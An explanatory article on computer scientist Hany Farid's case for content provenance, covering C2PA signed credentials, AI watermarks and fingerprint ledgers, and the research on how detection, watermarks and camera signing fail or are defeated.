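# Hany Farid on content provenance, watermarking and C2PA

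## Why Farid wants more than detection

Hany Farid is a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who helped found digital image forensics, the study of whether a photograph or recording is genuine. For most of his career he has built methods that find fakes by examining the content itself. Since at least 2019 he has also argued that these methods cannot be the only defence. He wants cameras and apps to sign recordings at capture, so that anyone can later check whether a file has changed. He also wants AI generators to mark what they produce. Both measures concern provenance, the record of where content came from and what people have done to it since. The best-known open standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

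Farid earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997, spent two years at MIT in brain and cognitive sciences, and joined the Dartmouth faculty in 1999. He moved to the University of California, Berkeley in 2019 and returned to Dartmouth in the summer of 2026. In 1999 people still altered photographs by hand, with programs such as Photoshop. Farid began by looking for the subtle computational traces that such edits leave in a file, according to Dartmouth's *Hany Farid Awarded McGuire Prize for Digital Forensics Work* (2026).

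A forgery from the 2004 presidential election turned Farid towards physics. Its maker had joined two photographs to show the candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at a protest against the Vietnam War. Farid reasoned that light should fall differently on people photographed in different places, according to Longreads' summary of Kai Kupferschmidt's profile of him in the journal Science. He also worked with Microsoft on PhotoDNA, which platforms use to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. He talks down detection even though he co-founded GetReal, a company that sells deepfake detection.

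### Passive and active forensics

Farid organises his argument around a distinction between passive and active techniques, which he draws in *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI*, an essay for the Content Authenticity Initiative. He advises the initiative, a community of companies, non-profits and academics that promotes the C2PA standard. Passive techniques assume no knowledge of where the content came from and no special recording equipment, so an analyst who has only the picture can use them. Active techniques embed a watermark in the content, or extract an identifying signature from it, when someone records or generates it.

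One passive test uses shadows. A straight line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads to the light. In a genuine photograph lit by one source, the lines from all the objects meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame. If a forger pastes in a figure from another photograph, its line will usually miss that point. Farid's group at Dartmouth wrote software that takes many shadows in an image and tests whether a single light could have cast them all.

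The test exists because people are bad at judging lighting by eye. Farid (2015) observed in *Photo Forensics* that most viewers can tell that the sun is somewhere to the right of a scene but place it inaccurately when asked to be precise, even though the picture holds plenty of information about its position. In ScienceBlog's *Dartmouth researchers develop new software to detect forged photos*, he called judgments of whether a shadow looks correct "highly unreliable". His method depends instead on whether the analyst has marked the right points, which a second analyst can check.

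But a person has to mark those points, matching the tip of the nose or the brim of the hat to the right spot on the shadow. Farid considered this fairly simple for a human analyst but "still out of reach of automation", and concluded that such tests cannot handle the volume of daily uploads. He wrote that in 2023 or later, and better machine vision could overturn his conclusion. Active methods avoid this problem because software can read a mark or look up a signature without understanding the scene. They depend on cooperation, first from whoever makes the camera or the generator and then from the platforms that show the result.

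### The argument from scale

In September 2019, Farid submitted written testimony, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology. He argued that no existing technology could handle the variety of deepfakes with the speed and accuracy that the internet demands. Facebook received about one billion uploads a day, and YouTube received 500 hours of video every minute (misprinted in the testimony as "500 hundred"), or 720,000 hours a day.

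"We'll spend three hours looking at this image," Farid says in *The deepfake detective*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist?, whereas a person scrolling past gives it a fraction of a second. At three hours each, checking one in every million of Facebook's daily uploads would take 375 analysts a full working day. Few such analysts exist. One expert in Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* estimated that roughly half a dozen companies and research firms in the United States do advanced forensic work. In a May 2024 column for the Content Authenticity Initiative's *This Month in Generative AI*, Farid wrote that he received requests to check content almost daily and answered them "time permitting".

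Automatic detectors are far quicker, but at this volume even a small error rate produces many mistakes. With a billion uploads a day, most of them genuine, a detector that wrongly flagged one genuine upload in a thousand would make about a million such mistakes daily.

For Farid, checking only the few items that spread would still be too slow. He told a Berkeley class that the half-life of an average social media post is under 90 seconds, and that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over". By the time an item has spread far enough to get an analyst's attention, most of the people who will ever see it have seen it. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reports Farid's remarks to the class from a New York Times profile of 14 June 2026.

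In his 2019 testimony, Farid also claimed that significantly more researchers work on making synthetic media than on detecting it, though he gave no count. Money could correct this imbalance, unlike the volume of uploads, and he asked that funding agencies spend at least as much on detecting fakes as on the computer vision and graphics research that makes them possible.

To handle the volume, he pointed to what he then called control-capture, in which an app or device signs a recording as it is made. He told the committee that this technology was available and could operate at internet scale, and disclosed in a footnote that he was a paid adviser to Truepic, a company that develops it. Checking signatures can work at that scale, since a computer can verify one almost instantly. But the method may not cover much of what people upload, because a computer can't verify a signature on a file that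 nobody signed.

### The liar's dividend

Even if detection worked perfectly on fakes, Farid would still see a gap, because some people need to show that a recording is real. In 2019 he asked what stops everyone from claiming that any digital evidence is fake if anything can be fake. The law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney named the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend" that same year, as *Don't Bring an AI Detector to a Deepfake Fight* recounts. The accusation is very easy to make and, as Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* points out, doesn't have to be true to be effective.

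Sometimes people doubt an image even though no one has falsely called it fake. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* describes a photograph of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro on Truth Social that was hard to believe because earlier posts there had contained AI-manipulated images. Ordinary viewers show the same suspicion in experiments. For *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 short videos, half of them real and half AI-generated. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they leaned consistently towards calling a video synthetic. Because of that bias, deepfakes also harm people who publish genuine footage.

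In February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump suggested that another country might have fired it, and Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. A tool that searches for signs of fakery gives only limited help to a viewer who wants to know what happened. If it finds none, the footage may be genuine or it may be a skillful fake.

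Passive forensics can refute a particular accusation of fakery. Farid's shadow method answered the old claim that the lighting in a 1969 moon landing photograph is wrong by showing that the shadows are consistent with one light. That makes the photograph physically plausible, but doesn't establish where or when it was taken. A signature made at capture offers positive evidence that the file has not changed since the recording. Farid described the difference to the committee as "telling us what is real instead of what is fake".

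In his testimony, Farid called for further development and deployment of "both control-capture and forensic technologies", rather than replacing one with the other. He also asked the large platforms to deploy such technology more aggressively and enforce their own rules. *Don't Bring an AI Detector to a Deepfake Fight* goes further and treats detection as the wrong approach altogether. Farid, who has kept building detectors, plainly disagrees.

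### Detection in 2026, by his own account

For years people asked Farid whether they would ever be unable to tell real from fake. His usual answer was "I don't know, but it hasn't happened yet." In the December 2024 edition of *This Month in Generative AI*, he admitted that he had begun to doubt that answer after trying the AI editing built into the camera of Google's Pixel 9 phone.

By mid-2026 the doubt had become much stronger. His research has found that most people can no longer distinguish real photographs, videos or voices from AI-generated ones, and he has begun to fail his own tests, according to PYMNTS. "I feel like I'm going blind," he told the New York Times. In July WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify images or video. In October CBS News reported that he estimates half of the content widely viewed on the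 internet is fake. This is one expert's estimate, and it depends heavily on what counts as "fake".

Other experts do no better by eye. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged the same 22 clips, 12 of them AI-manipulated, and the specialists had no advantage. Both groups did worse than chance on the extended videos, where the students were right 39.6% of the time and the specialists 28.8%. The specialist group was small, and a specialist in AI is not a trained forensic analyst, but the result suggests that Farid's experience is not unusual.

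Farid has not given up on forensics. He told the same Berkeley class that he remained confident in his abilities and that the problem was how long each investigation takes. Journalists still rely on him. In *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*, an August episode of the 404 Media podcast, Maiberg (2026) introduced Farid as the person he calls when he needs help with an image.

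Farid's fullest account of what still works in detection is in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. His company looks for a trace that many generators leave and that it expects to be measurable even after someone recompresses or resizes the file, then builds a technique to find it. In court, he can point to a specific artifact, whereas a less careful witness would have to tell the jury that a computer classified the file as fake. He also wants very few false alarms, because people ignore a detector that keeps going off, as they do car alarms.

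Farid is most hopeful about detecting fakes in live video calls. An impostor on a call has to produce the fake in real time, while the detector can wait five seconds and collect hundreds of frames. Someone making a file can work on it all day before releasing it. Farid therefore expects detectors to become reliable on streams before files. He has an interest in saying so, because GetReal sells a product for calls, but the reasoning is sound. It also implies that detection is harder for the photographs and videos people post, which is where provenance is supposed to help.

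Some evidence suggests that detection tools are struggling, as human viewers are. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) summarises Farid as saying that deepfakes now evade tools he created to spot them, but it does not name the tools or give their failure rates. *Reality Perception Gap* illustrates one way this can happen. Some detectors use the characteristic pattern that generators leave in a frame's fine, high-frequency detail. Ten rounds of social media compression removed most of that detail from a frame made by the video generator Wan2.2, and what remained resembled a real frame more closely than the original output did. This is only one example, and Farid says he chooses traces that survive such treatment, but he has fewer to choose from when compression destroys the others.

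Farid's loss of trust in his own eyes adds little, by itself, to the case for provenance. He was calling visual judgement unreliable long before image generators were any good, and his shadow test was designed not to rely on it. An expert who can no longer tell real images from fake ones by eye has a reason to measure, but measurement is still passive forensics. The failure of his tools would be a stronger reason for provenance, if it is widespread. The delay he described to his students is also a stronger reason, because it would remain even if every analysis were correct.

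People's declining ability to spot fakes by eye matters indirectly, because it adds to the problem of scale. When fakes were crude, viewers and reporters dismissed many of them at a glance, and only the doubtful ones reached an analyst. Once people can't tell by looking, everything is doubtful, and the few people who can do the three-hour examination have far more to examine.

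## Signing recordings when they are made: Truepic and C2PA

The control-capture that Farid recommended to Congress in 2019 begins inside the camera. Truepic, the company he was advising, sells it as controlled capture.

### Controlled capture

Farid told the committee that the device extracts a "unique digital signature" from the content as it records. He meant a short code computed from the recording, which most engineers would call a hash or a fingerprint. The device then signs the code cryptographically and sends the result to a secure central server or to a distributed ledger such as a blockchain, a list shared by many computers so that no single one can change it undetected. To check a copy found online later, someone computes the code again and compares it with the stored one.

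The device has a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret, and its maker publishes the other. The device uses the secret key to turn the code into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the code. Changing the picture changes its code, and a forger who has only the public key can't make a signature that matches the new code.

In 2019, Farid didn't specify the kind of code, which determines what a match can show. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing a single pixel gives an entirely different result. It can show that two files are identical, but it can't match a photograph to the smaller copy that a website made of it. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same after resizing or recompression, so it can find that copy, but it may miss a small malicious edit. Farid wanted to compare the stored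 code with "any version of the same content found online", which requires a perceptual hash. His later essay for the Content Authenticity Initiative specified one, kept in a central ledger. A match there shows that a copy descends from a registered recording, but not that every detail is unchanged.

In a March 2023 Route Fifty article, *Watermarking ChatGPT, DALL-E and other generative AIs could help protect against fraud*, Farid described a camera app that signs content as it records and adds the signature to a central list of trusted signatures. He wrote that C2PA had released an open specification to support this approach and that, with members including Adobe, Microsoft, Intel and the BBC, it was well placed to get the technology widely deployed. The C2PA standard supports signing at capture, but it usually keeps the record somewhere other than a central list.

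### What a C2PA record contains

A C2PA record is normally stored inside the photo, video or audio file. C2PA (2025) calls the record a manifest and divides it into assertions, a claim and a signature.

Assertions are statements about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds, lets companies add their own, and requires two in every record. One lists actions, such as "created", "edited" or "published". The other, the hard binding, is typically a cryptographic hash that ties the record to that exact file. The claim gathers the assertions, and the signature covers the claim. If an attacker swaps the picture, it no longer matches the hash, and replacing the hash too makes the signature invalid.

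Anybody can generate a pair of keys and sign a file, so a viewer also needs to know whose key it was. C2PA uses certificates for this, in the same format that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. A certificate authority issues a certificate linking a key to a signer, such as a camera or a newsroom, and C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. Because certificates expire, the record can include a time-stamp from a trusted third party, which shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. A camera with no internet connection can sign first and get the time-stamp later.

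The viewer's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature with the public key and looks for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. If these checks pass, the viewer learns who signed the file and what the signer stated about it. C2PA makes no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'". An editor who brightened a sky and also removed a bystander could sign a record that mentions only the brightening. The signature would identify the editor as the record's signer but would not reveal the omission, although anyone who had the original could compare the two images.

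### One photograph, from camera to feed

Suppose an agency photographer covers a protest with a Canon EOS R5 Mark II, one of two models in the system Canon (2026) introduced for news organisations in May. When she presses the shutter, the camera hashes the image, records that it created the file, adds details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record. Canon's system issues the certificate and applies a trusted time-stamp.

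An editor at the picture desk crops the photograph and lightens the shadows, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Software that supports C2PA writes a second record, which lists the edits, includes a hash of the new version and identifies the camera's original as its "parent". The software also checks the camera's record and notes the result. A reader who opens the picture on the agency's website can follow the chain of records back to the camera. If the editor uses a program that doesn't support C2PA, the chain breaks. The agency can still sign the finished picture, but readers are then relying on the agency alone.

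Next, someone posts the photograph to a social network. Many platforms strip metadata and signatures from what they distribute, according to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, leaving the photograph indistinguishable from one that was never signed. Some platforms handle credentials better. In GetReal's *Today's Fight Against Malicious Digital Media* (2025), Farid describes LinkedIn verifying the credential on an image made with ChatGPT and displaying a small "cr" symbol that opens the image's history.

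A ledger makes the most difference when a platform strips the record from a file, because a copy on a server survives and a viewer can search for it with the picture itself. C2PA allows this as an option, with a watermark or a fingerprint as the search key, and recommends that a person review fingerprint matches because they are approximate. It leaves it to others to run the server, pay for it and decide who may search it.

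### Farid's ties to both sides of the business

Farid's connection with Truepic began in 2018, when it bought Fourandsix Technologies, a company he had co-founded in 2011. Fourandsix's software looked for manipulation in existing photographs. Truepic put Farid on its board of advisers to help build a product for checking pictures not taken with a controlled camera. In 2019 he disclosed to Congress that the role was paid.

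The role continued into 2026. Truepic (2023) named him as an adviser in October 2023, and its *About us* page lists him alongside Kerry Whorton Cooper, who joined the board in January 2026 (Truepic, 2026). The page still gives his Berkeley post, which he left that summer, so it may be months out of date. It doesn't show whether Truepic still pays him.

Farid became an adviser to the Content Authenticity Initiative in June 2023, three months after the essay in which he praised C2PA. He had attended the initiative's first planning meeting, at Adobe in January 2020, and privately thought then that "this isn't going anywhere". In 2025 he was delighted to admit that he had been wrong. His doubt seems at odds with his confident testimony four months before the meeting, but the two are compatible if he trusted the engineering and doubted that companies would cooperate.

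Farid also works on detection as co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal, according to The Cairo Review's *Hany Farid*. The company reported $17.5 million in funding in mid-2025.

He has not always disclosed these ties as clearly as he did in 2019. In November 2024 he told a Senate subcommittee that signing at the point of creation was "the only technology that works at that scale", meaning billions of uploads a day. A Truepic executive also testified at the hearing. The biography in his prepared statement lists his academic posts and honours but not Truepic, the initiative or GetReal (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, 2025).

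Farid has competing business interests. Truepic can make a better case to customers when detectors fail, and GetReal can when files lose their credentials. His 2025 article for GetReal moves from lost credentials to the company's forensic work within a few lines. These interests don't make his arguments wrong, and outsiders can test most of them because they concern how the technology behaves.

### Can anyone tamper with a signature unnoticed?

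In the 2023 essay that Route Fifty republished, Farid wrote that there is "no way to tamper with this signature without leaving evidence". He is right about changes to a signed file, as long as nobody has stolen the key. But if someone removes the record, the file looks like one that never had it. Only a viewer who knows that there should be a signature, or who can find it on a central list, will notice the loss. Farid's design included such a list, so his claim is stronger for his own scheme than for a C2PA record kept only in the file.

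He also wrote that signed recordings can be "verified as human-generated", which goes too far. A camera will sign a genuine photograph of actors staging an arrest, or of whatever is on a screen. To help detect photographs of screens, Truepic built a prototype phone that sealed a depth map of the scene into each file, and Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional. Neither would detect a staged arrest. A signed time and place do help against the simpler trick of passing off an old picture as a new one.

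Farid was more careful in his essay for the Content Authenticity Initiative, where he called the active approach "agnostic as to the truthfulness or value of content". He still said its goal was to distinguish human-recorded content from AI-generated content. Even meeting that goal requires the camera to sign only what came through its lens.

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that made the Z6III its first camera to support C2PA signing, a feature aimed mainly at media organisations and professional creators. Eight days later the company confirmed a fault. Adam Horshack, a Nikon user, had found that he could misuse one of the camera's functions to get a signature on a picture the camera had not taken. He later obtained one for an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He didn't need to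 break any cryptography, because the camera had signed those exact pixels with its real key, and a viewer's software would therefore find the signature valid.

Nikon suspended the service, which only stopped new users from installing certificates. It then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Revocation discredits honest photographs signed with those certificates along with the forged ones. It also works only if the viewer's software checks for it, and some verification sites went on accepting the forgeries, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled almost a year later.

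C2PA can fairly say that the fault was in one company's product and not in the standard. It now runs a conformance programme that sets security requirements for products and records a security level in each signer's certificate. But a viewer sees only a valid signature and has to trust that every manufacturer on the list built its camera properly, a condition that Farid's sentence should include.

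### Which cameras and phones can sign

Leica's M11-P was the first camera with Content Credentials built in, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How it works*. Canon's system works with the EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and Canon began offering it in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers at the start of December 2026, after serving news organisations for some time, according to Pageau's *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers* (2026). Individual photographers can now share the result of a check as a web page, but they need a paid licence, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The service covers only still images.

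Phones matter far more than any of these. Truepic cites a market researcher's estimate that people were already taking 85% of all pictures on smartphones in 2017. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip works with Truepic's software to sign photos and videos, but a phone maker still has to build the feature into its camera. In the meantime, anyone can install ProofMode, a camera app that embeds credentials at capture.

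### When the credential is missing

A photograph can therefore lack a credential for many innocent reasons. The phone may not support signing, the photographer may have switched it off, or a platform may have removed the credential. Some publishers also choose not to join C2PA. One participant in a discussion reported by Tech Policy Press worked for a long-established news organisation that had declined because its brand already gave it credibility and a second mark might weaken that.

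A missing credential is weak evidence today that a picture is fake, because few genuine pictures reach viewers with one. Suppose a picture has an even chance of being fake, and no fakes carry a valid credential. If 2% of genuine pictures reached viewers with a credential, its absence would raise the probability of a fake from 50% to only 50.5%. If 90% did, its absence would raise the probability to 91%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the exact figures, an unsigned picture becomes more suspicious as more genuine pictures carry credentials. Farid wants wide adoption, but it would also put the burden of proof on honest people who cannot or dare not sign their pictures.

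WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, foresaw this in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), which draws on 21 interviews with companies, researchers and practitioners. WITNESS had itself released one of the earliest signing apps, now called ProofMode, with the Guardian Project in 2013, but it worried about what would happen once authentication became an obligation.

Some people lack the equipment or connection to sign their recordings reliably. They use older phones, live where bandwidth and GPS are poor, or have modified their phone's operating system so that an app can no longer verify the device. Others have a suitable phone but good reason not to sign what they film. Someone filming abuses under an authoritarian government may already be under surveillance, and data about when and where she filmed could identify her. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item* lists the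 camera, the date and time, and the photographer among the details in a record. If courts, newsrooms and platforms come to expect such records, she will have to choose between her safety and being believed. WITNESS wanted authentication to be "a signal rather than the signal" of trust, with people free to opt in or out without prejudice.

C2PA has adopted part of this position. It describes the standard as opt-in, has a task force on threats and harms, and lets cameras sign offline, which helps where connections are poor. Truepic designed its prototype phone so that it didn't need to identify the user or the device, and its executive told the Senate that credentials should not be "stamps of blind trust". Paquin, a member of C2PA's technical working group, wrote in June 2025 that signing all images and videos has significant privacy implications, including for newsrooms that need to protect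 their sources, and that the specification still has limits on protecting privacy. He hopes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, could eventually certify a recording while keeping its maker anonymous.

Farid does not address these concerns in his 2019 testimony, his 2023 essays or his 2024 Senate statement, apart from conceding that the method needs special hardware or software. The omission is surprising because his 2019 CV lists advisory posts at Berkeley's Human Rights Center and with the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, both of which deal with the kind of footage that WITNESS had in mind. An opt-in rule only partly answers the objection, because it lets a witness leave the signature off but can't stop an editor or a judge from holding that against her.

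## Marking and fingerprinting AI-generated content

Farid wants AI generators to add a watermark to the pictures they make, a signal in the content that software can read. Because the watermark is in the pixels, it stays with a picture when a platform strips the file's metadata.

### Every tenth pixel

Farid explains watermarks with a simple example. An image file stores each pixel's colour as numbers from 0 to 255. The generator makes every tenth number even, changing odd ones by one. The change is too small to see, but a program can check for it immediately.

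The scheme makes one in ten pixel values even, which is 100,000 values in a one-megapixel image. In an unmarked photograph, about half of those values would be even. If each is as likely to be odd as even, the chance that 20 in a row are even is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. A program that finds all 100,000 even can therefore rule out coincidence.

The mark can also carry a message, for instance by using an odd value for 1 and an even value for 0. In the essay that Route Fifty republished in March 2023, Farid suggested including one code for the software and another for the user. Microsoft has since built something similar. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, found that the two apps send the user's prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation and receive a unique identifier. They then generate the image on the user's computer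 and hide the identifier in its pixels. The setting for visible watermarks doesn't control this hidden one. If the server keeps a record of who sent each prompt, the identifier can be used to trace the image to that person. This helps investigators, but it may surprise users who thought the image stayed on their computer.

Resizing destroys Farid's simple mark. If someone halves the width of the image, the software might average a marked value of 118 with its neighbour of 120 and produce 119, which is odd. The marked pixels also move, so the program checks the wrong places and finds that about half the values are even, as in any unmarked photograph.

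A useful watermark must survive resizing, cropping, colour adjustment and conversion to another format. Robust schemes therefore alter broader patterns of brightness across the image, and their detectors tolerate some errors. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that hides 256 bits in an image, in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They counted the mark as present if the detector read at least 75% of the bits correctly. On unmarked images, it got about 50% right, as expected from guessing. They then simulated taking a screenshot of 500 marked images by shrinking, compressing and re-enlarging them. The detector still read at least 90% of the bits correctly in every image.

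### Marking text

A word has no spare digits to adjust, so marking text requires a different method. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from several likely ones. The developer secretly tags part of the vocabulary and makes the model slightly prefer tagged words, so it might write "comprehend" instead of "understand". Someone who knows which words are tagged can check for the mark by counting them.

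Farid wrote that watermarking text by making the model favor tagged words doesn't work on short tweets but generally does on texts of 800 words or more. If half of all words are tagged and the watermark raises their share to 60%, a 20-word post would contain about 12 tagged words instead of 10, and ordinary writing varies by more than that. An 800-word text would contain about 480 instead of 400, while the count would typically vary by chance by only about 14.

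Scientific American reported in *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough* (August 2023) that Farid considered text the hardest content to mark because it holds the least data. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that paraphrasing, by hand or with a tool, can defeat every text watermark. Despite this weakness, Anthropic now marks the text its Claude models write by biasing their choice of words, and Google appears to do something similar with Gemini, according to Masnick (2026) in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*.

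### From "key method" to mitigation

In March 2023 Farid called watermarking a key method against the abuse of generative AI and described the better schemes as "robust – though not impervious". Anyone can change the code of an open model, so users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could delete the watermarking function that came with it. For open models, Farid proposed that developers mark all the training images instead. The model would then reproduce the mark in whatever it generated, and there would be no separate function to delete.

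By August he had largely given up on this idea. "It's sort of too late," he told Scientific American, because developers had already released open models trained on unmarked images, and retraining them wouldn't remove the old copies from circulation. The same objection applied in March, when he noted in his essay that Stable Diffusion was open source. In the same essay, he expected unscrupulous developers to ignore any watermarking rule, and wanted app stores, cloud services and the code-sharing site GitHub to ban their software. A ban would partly answer the objection by making unmarked generators harder to find, but it wouldn't reach copies people already have.

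In August he also called watermarking a "mitigation strategy", not an elimination strategy, and compared it to locking a front door that a burglar can still break down. This is largely consistent with what he wrote in March, that marking and signing would not prevent all abuse. The comparison raises the question of how hard watermarks are to defeat.

### Removing a watermark

In October 2023 Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said of the image watermarks his group had tested, "We broke all of them." The group had attacked both faint marks, which change the pixels very little, and stronger ones. Feizi saw "no hope" for the faint kind, according to *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*, a Wired article reposted by TRAILS. The group's paper, *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023), was more measured and concluded that designing a robust watermark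 was "challenging, but not necessarily impossible".

Farid did not dispute the result. He told Wired that watermarks were well known to be vulnerable, that nobody thought they would be enough on their own, and that robust ones were still "part of the solution". Tom Goldstein, another Maryland computer scientist, likewise thought it acceptable for a system to catch only less skilled fakers.

After the Maryland attacks, it still seemed possible that a company could protect its watermark by keeping the design secret. In 2025 researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a tool for removing watermarks that needs neither knowledge of the design nor access to the detector. Every such watermark must be invisible and survive ordinary editing, which leaves a designer few places to hide the signal. UnMarker looks for unusual patterns in those places and disrupts them. The University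 of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that it worked more than half the time on different AI models, including those that use Google's SynthID watermark and Meta's Stable Signature. The title overstates that result, since a watermark that survives in a fair share of cases is some defence. But a forger who can generate many versions of a picture only needs to remove the watermark from one of them.

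Goonatilake and Ateniese's *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) is more favourable to Farid. It argues that someone who removes a watermark wants the image to pass as ordinary, but that the removal may itself leave traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested six removal methods, including UnMarker, and trained a separate detector for each on examples of that method's output. At a target false-alarm rate of 1% on clean images, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed images. In a stricter test of five methods, only one of 750 outputs had lost its watermark, kept its quality and escaped detection.

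These detectors were trained on the same tool they were meant to detect, so a forger with a new tool might evade them more often. The method also falsely flags one in every hundred clean images, which makes it better suited to an investigator who already doubts a particular picture than to a platform that has to scan everything. Used that way, it supports Farid's case for combining watermarks with forensics, because it can catch someone who has defeated the watermark.

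### SynthID in use

Farid has said that Google's watermark helps his investigations. Without it, he can spend three hours on one picture. If he finds the mark, he quickly knows that an AI tool made or altered the picture, but he still has to work out whether the alteration matters.

A missing SynthID watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a test of 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 posted on X in late April 2026, just as OpenAI was starting to add SynthID. None of the 145 images posted before 25 April had the watermark, and 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did. The detector found no watermark in the test's non-AI images. An investigator could therefore give considerable weight to a detected watermark, but would have been wrong to conclude that the other 164 images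 were not AI-generated.

According to Giret (2026), in *Google Makes its SynthID AI Content Detector Available to Everyone*, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026. The detector covers images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI and other partners. Farid's approach needs public detectors like this one, but they also let attackers check whether they have defeated the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before releasing a detector. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that, in a small test on 20 images, SynthID withstood one removal method but failed against more advanced ones.

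### Fingerprints as a second layer

People can remove watermarks, so Farid would supplement them with the same central ledger of perceptual hashes, or fingerprints, that he proposed for camera recordings. Platforms would check uploads against this ledger.

A simple fingerprint divides an image into blocks and measures the average brightness of each. It writes 1 for a block brighter than the image's overall average and 0 for a darker one. Here are made-up values for an image of eight blocks and a recompressed copy:

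| | Brightness of the eight blocks | Overall average | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210, 190, 95, 60, 150, 112, 40, 35 | 111.5 | 11001100 |
| Copy | 205, 186, 94, 61, 147, 108, 42, 37 | 110 | 11001000 |

Every brightness value has changed, but the codes differ in only one place, where the sixth block fell just below the average. The codes of two unrelated images would differ in about four of the eight places. If the platform counts codes with one difference as a match, it finds the copy.

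Eight bits are far too few in practice, because about one unrelated image in 28 would match by chance. If codes were random and had 64 bits, and the platform accepted up to ten differences, an unrelated image would match about once in 100 million comparisons. A ledger with a billion entries would still return around ten false matches for each picture looked up. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more of the genuine copies. Having people review the matches brings back some of the human labour that Farid hoped active methods would avoid.

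### Planted watermarks and false matches

Farid wrote that watermarks and fingerprints can both be made cryptographically secure, "making it very difficult to forge". His teaching example, a watermark that makes every tenth pixel even, shows why a watermark needs this protection. Anyone who knows the rule can apply it to a genuine news photograph, and a checker will then report the photograph as AI-generated. A politician could have someone do this in order to dismiss a real picture as fake.

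A secret key helps because a forger without it doesn't know which pattern to add, but the forger may be able to copy the pattern from an image that already has it. The Maryland group showed that an attacker can make a detector find a watermark in a picture a person made. Young and colleagues consider moving a mark from one file to another difficult but not impossible, especially with machine learning. After such a transfer, the detector would read a valid identifier that belongs to a different picture.

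Fingerprints offer some protection here. If the identifier on a photograph of a protest leads to a ledger entry for a cartoon dog, the fingerprints won't match and the fraud is obvious. This works only if each image has its own identifier and somebody keeps the ledger. If a mark carries only the label "AI-generated", the checker has no recorded fingerprint to compare with the image.

Fingerprint matching has to tolerate small differences, or it would miss resized copies. An attacker can use that tolerance to adjust the pixels of one picture until its fingerprint matches that of another. Cryptography can't remove this weakness, although signatures can stop people altering a ledger's entries. Longer fingerprints make the attack harder but take more computation and storage. Farid's claim therefore holds for the entries in a ledger and, to a lesser degree, for a watermark with a secret key, but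 it is too strong for fingerprint matching.

### Microsoft's sixty combinations

If each layer can fail, a platform needs to know what to conclude when the layers give different results. Young and colleagues addressed this question in their study, which Microsoft released in February 2026. They assumed that a company generates an image on secure servers, attaches a signed C2PA credential, adds a watermark and records a fingerprint. The watermark and the fingerprint both point to a stored copy of the credential. The researchers then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might find after various attacks and errors.

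Only 20 of them justified high confidence about where the file came from. In 16, the credential was still attached and its cryptographic hash matched the file, so the other two layers made no difference. In the remaining four, the credential was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored credential whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint match never justified high confidence without one of the other layers.

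These figures count types of outcome, and don't mean that a third of pictures can be verified. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result until C2PA is more common. A credential recovered through a watermark earns high confidence only if the file's hash still matches. When a platform strips the credential and recompresses the image, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash no longer matches, so the result counts as low confidence. Young and colleagues would generally withhold such results from the public but make them available to forensic investigators.

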